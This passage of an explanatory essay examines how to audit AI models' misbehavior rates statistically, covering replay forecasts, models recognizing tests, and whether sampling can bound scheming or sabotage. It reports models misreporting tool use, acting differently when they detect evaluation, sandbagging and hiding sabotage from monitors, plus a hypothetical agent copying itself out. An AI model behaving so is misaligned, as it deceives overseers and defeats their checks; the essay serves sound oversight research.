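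Across three new releases, a category's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the replay forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the replay setup and the live product.

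It is less clear that replays are better than simply assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. That assumption did about as well overall, and the preregistered test did not support the claim that replays were better. Replays did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially. They also beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat it as confirmatory. The researchers all work at OpenAI, and outsiders can't check the results against the private conversations.

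An outside auditor could replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Estimates from the public data are therefore too imprecise for a tight bound, but accurate enough to detect a tenfold mistake.

Rates in deployment also change without a new release. In the same data, the median variation between weeks within a single release was larger than the median change between consecutive releases, although OpenAI was also updating the model's standing instructions during that time. A claim about deployment therefore needs a date, and auditors have to repeat the measurement.

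### When the model recognizes the test

Reweighting works only if the model behaves the same way on a test item as on a matching real one, and a model that recognizes tests might not. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read finished transcripts and classify each as a test or real use. For each kind of conventional test, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py", seemed to drive most of these judgments. The results show that the model can distinguish tests from real use when asked, but not that it noticed while working or acted differently as a result. In 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from alignment tests, the model wrote in its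 reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Suppose the model recognizes a share *r* of test items and always behaves safely on those. If recognition is unrelated to how risky an item is, the failure rate on the test is only 1 − *r* times the true rate, so the auditor has to divide the bound by 1 − *r*, just as for reviewers who miss failures. With *r* at 26.8%, the running audit's bound of 2.6% becomes 3.5%. At 90% it becomes 26%, and at 98.9% it exceeds 100%, so the audit no longer limits the rate at all. More reviews can't help much because the uncertainty about *r* is far larger than the sampling error.

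Recognition can also shift the rate in the opposite direction, because a model may behave worse when it reasons that its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way. The auditor usually doesn't know the size or direction of the error.

The best remedy is to use items that the model can't tell from real use. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones. Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access. A GPT-5.4 judge that compared simulated runs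 with real ones then picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those aids, it did so 11.6% of the time. The test is demanding because the judge saw both runs side by side, but a newer model may notice things that GPT-5.4 didn't.

### Can a sampled rate say anything about strategic misbehavior?

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda" and reports behavior consistent with it in controlled tests. Some people would apply the usual sampling methods to such behavior, as long as the auditor states the population. Others think an average over items is nearly useless for this purpose, because a scheming model would fail only at moments the sample doesn't include.

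The guarantee from sampling comes from the random draw, so it holds however the failures are arranged. If 200 of the 20,000 transcripts contain sabotage, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the sabotage is spread evenly or confined to a single obscure type of task. A scheming model can't arrange its sabotage to avoid a draw made after its runs are finished. The same reasoning applies to real traffic, where the population can include the moments that worry the critics.

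The critics can accept all of this and still object to the choice of population. Suppose a model would commit sabotage only when it had access to something valuable and thought nobody was watching, and suppose those conditions occur in 1 run in 50,000. Even if the model committed sabotage in every such run, 300 clean reviews would be 99.4% as likely as for a model that never does, so they would barely help distinguish the two. An average also gives every item the same weight, although a single run in which an agent copies itself to an outside server could matter more than thousands of minor violations.

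A defender of sampling can reply that the auditor should use a different denominator, by building a population of opportunities and estimating how often the model takes them. If the model would act on at least 20% of them, 14 independent tests have more than a 95% chance of catching it at least once. Such rates can be high. In Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack, the rate was 83%.

This reply works for models that are careless or easily tempted. For a model that deliberately hides its intentions, it works only if the auditor can think of the right opportunities and make them convincing, and a scheming model has the most reason to suspect those tests. If it recognizes them all, the 14 clean results share that one cause and provide almost no evidence.

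Sampling real traffic after the fact avoids that problem, but reviewers may still fail to recognize sabotage when they see it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Those results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that the model can do these things but not how likely it is to do them otherwise. Still, if reviewers catch only 5% of well-hidden sabotage, 300 reviews that find none rule out only sabotage rates above about 20%.

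The critics are therefore right about tests, which provide little evidence about strategic misbehavior unless there is separate evidence that the model didn't recognize them as tests. The defenders have the better argument about real traffic, but their claim covers only misbehavior that a reviewer could detect and that is frequent enough to show up in a sample of the size used. Neither method can rule out a rare, well-hidden and catastrophic failure, so the argument that one won't happen has to rest on other evidence, such as restrictions on what the model can access.

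### How to judge a published audit

A reader can check a published rate only if the report gives the facts behind it:

- the model version, settings and safeguards, and the unit that received a verdict
- the list from which the auditor drew the items, including its size and what it left out
- how the auditor chose the items, with the size of each stratum and the number reviewed in it
- the counts of safe, unsafe and undetermined items in each stratum
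- the verdict rule, who or what applied it, and how often they make mistakes
- the number of separate tasks or templates, and the runs of each
- what the auditor fixed in advance, including the stopping rule and the number of claims
- for any claim about deployment, the traffic mix and the evidence on test recognition

Most of this takes no extra work, because the auditor already needs it for the calculation. Dobi and colleagues save the sampled items, their weights, and the versions of the policy, prompt and judge for every daily run, and an outside checker could use the same records. The judge's version matters because an automated judge needs to be validated again whenever the model behind it changes, as Dubois and colleagues advise.

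In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none that described how the items depended on each other.

In the Astra system card, published in September 2026, OpenAI carefully qualifies the results from its benchmark of challenging prompts. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic and that it ran the tests without the product's additional safeguards. For a fixed set of attacks designed to get around the model's refusals, it gives 95% confidence intervals and explains that half the prompts came from an attacking model it had not used in training. In a revision six days after publication, it added that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

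Its results on hidden instructions in web pages and documents show why the unit matters. The model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate per query therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction on that set of attacks. But an agent that faced 1,000 independent attacks of the same quality would still have about an 88% chance of failing to resist at least one.

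The claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol needs more caution. OpenAI's overview supports it partly with a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. The overview gives the ratio without the two counts, and the strength of the evidence depends on them. If the counts were 200 and 400, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.42 to 0.59. If they were 4 and 8, it would run from about 0.15 to 1.7, which is consistent with Astra being worse.

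A monitor's flag is also less reliable than a careful review. In the same overview, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If that lowered the monitor's sensitivity from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags would halve with no change in behavior. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects limits better, so the improvement may be real, but confirming it from the flag ratio would require careful reviews of flagged and unflagged tasks from both models.

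Williams and colleagues give an example of a more precise claim. They wanted to rule out new kinds of misalignment that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's responses. In a sample of roughly 700,000, a behavior that common would appear 20 times on average and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten such behaviors, which brings the total error to 5%. The claim depends mostly on their stated assumption that their search finds anything that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one fairly common behavior, but stating the assumption lets readers see which part of the claim to question.

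The same evidence can support one sentence and not another that sounds much like it:

| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random reviews, none unsafe | "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of these transcripts contain a failure that our reviewers would catch." | "The model does not behave unsafely." |
| 24 unsafe among 60 flagged and 240 unflagged reviews | "We estimate that 0.8% to 1.7% of the 20,000 transcripts are unsafe." | "8% of transcripts are unsafe." |
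| A targeted search that found 15 unsafe transcripts | "At least 15 transcripts are unsafe." | "Unsafe behavior is rare." |
| A failure rate on hard prompts that fell from 7.7% to 0.0% | "The new model failed far less often on these prompts." | "The new version has eliminated this behavior." |
| Half as many flags on simulated tasks | "The monitor raised half as many flags." | "The new model is half as likely to misbehave." |
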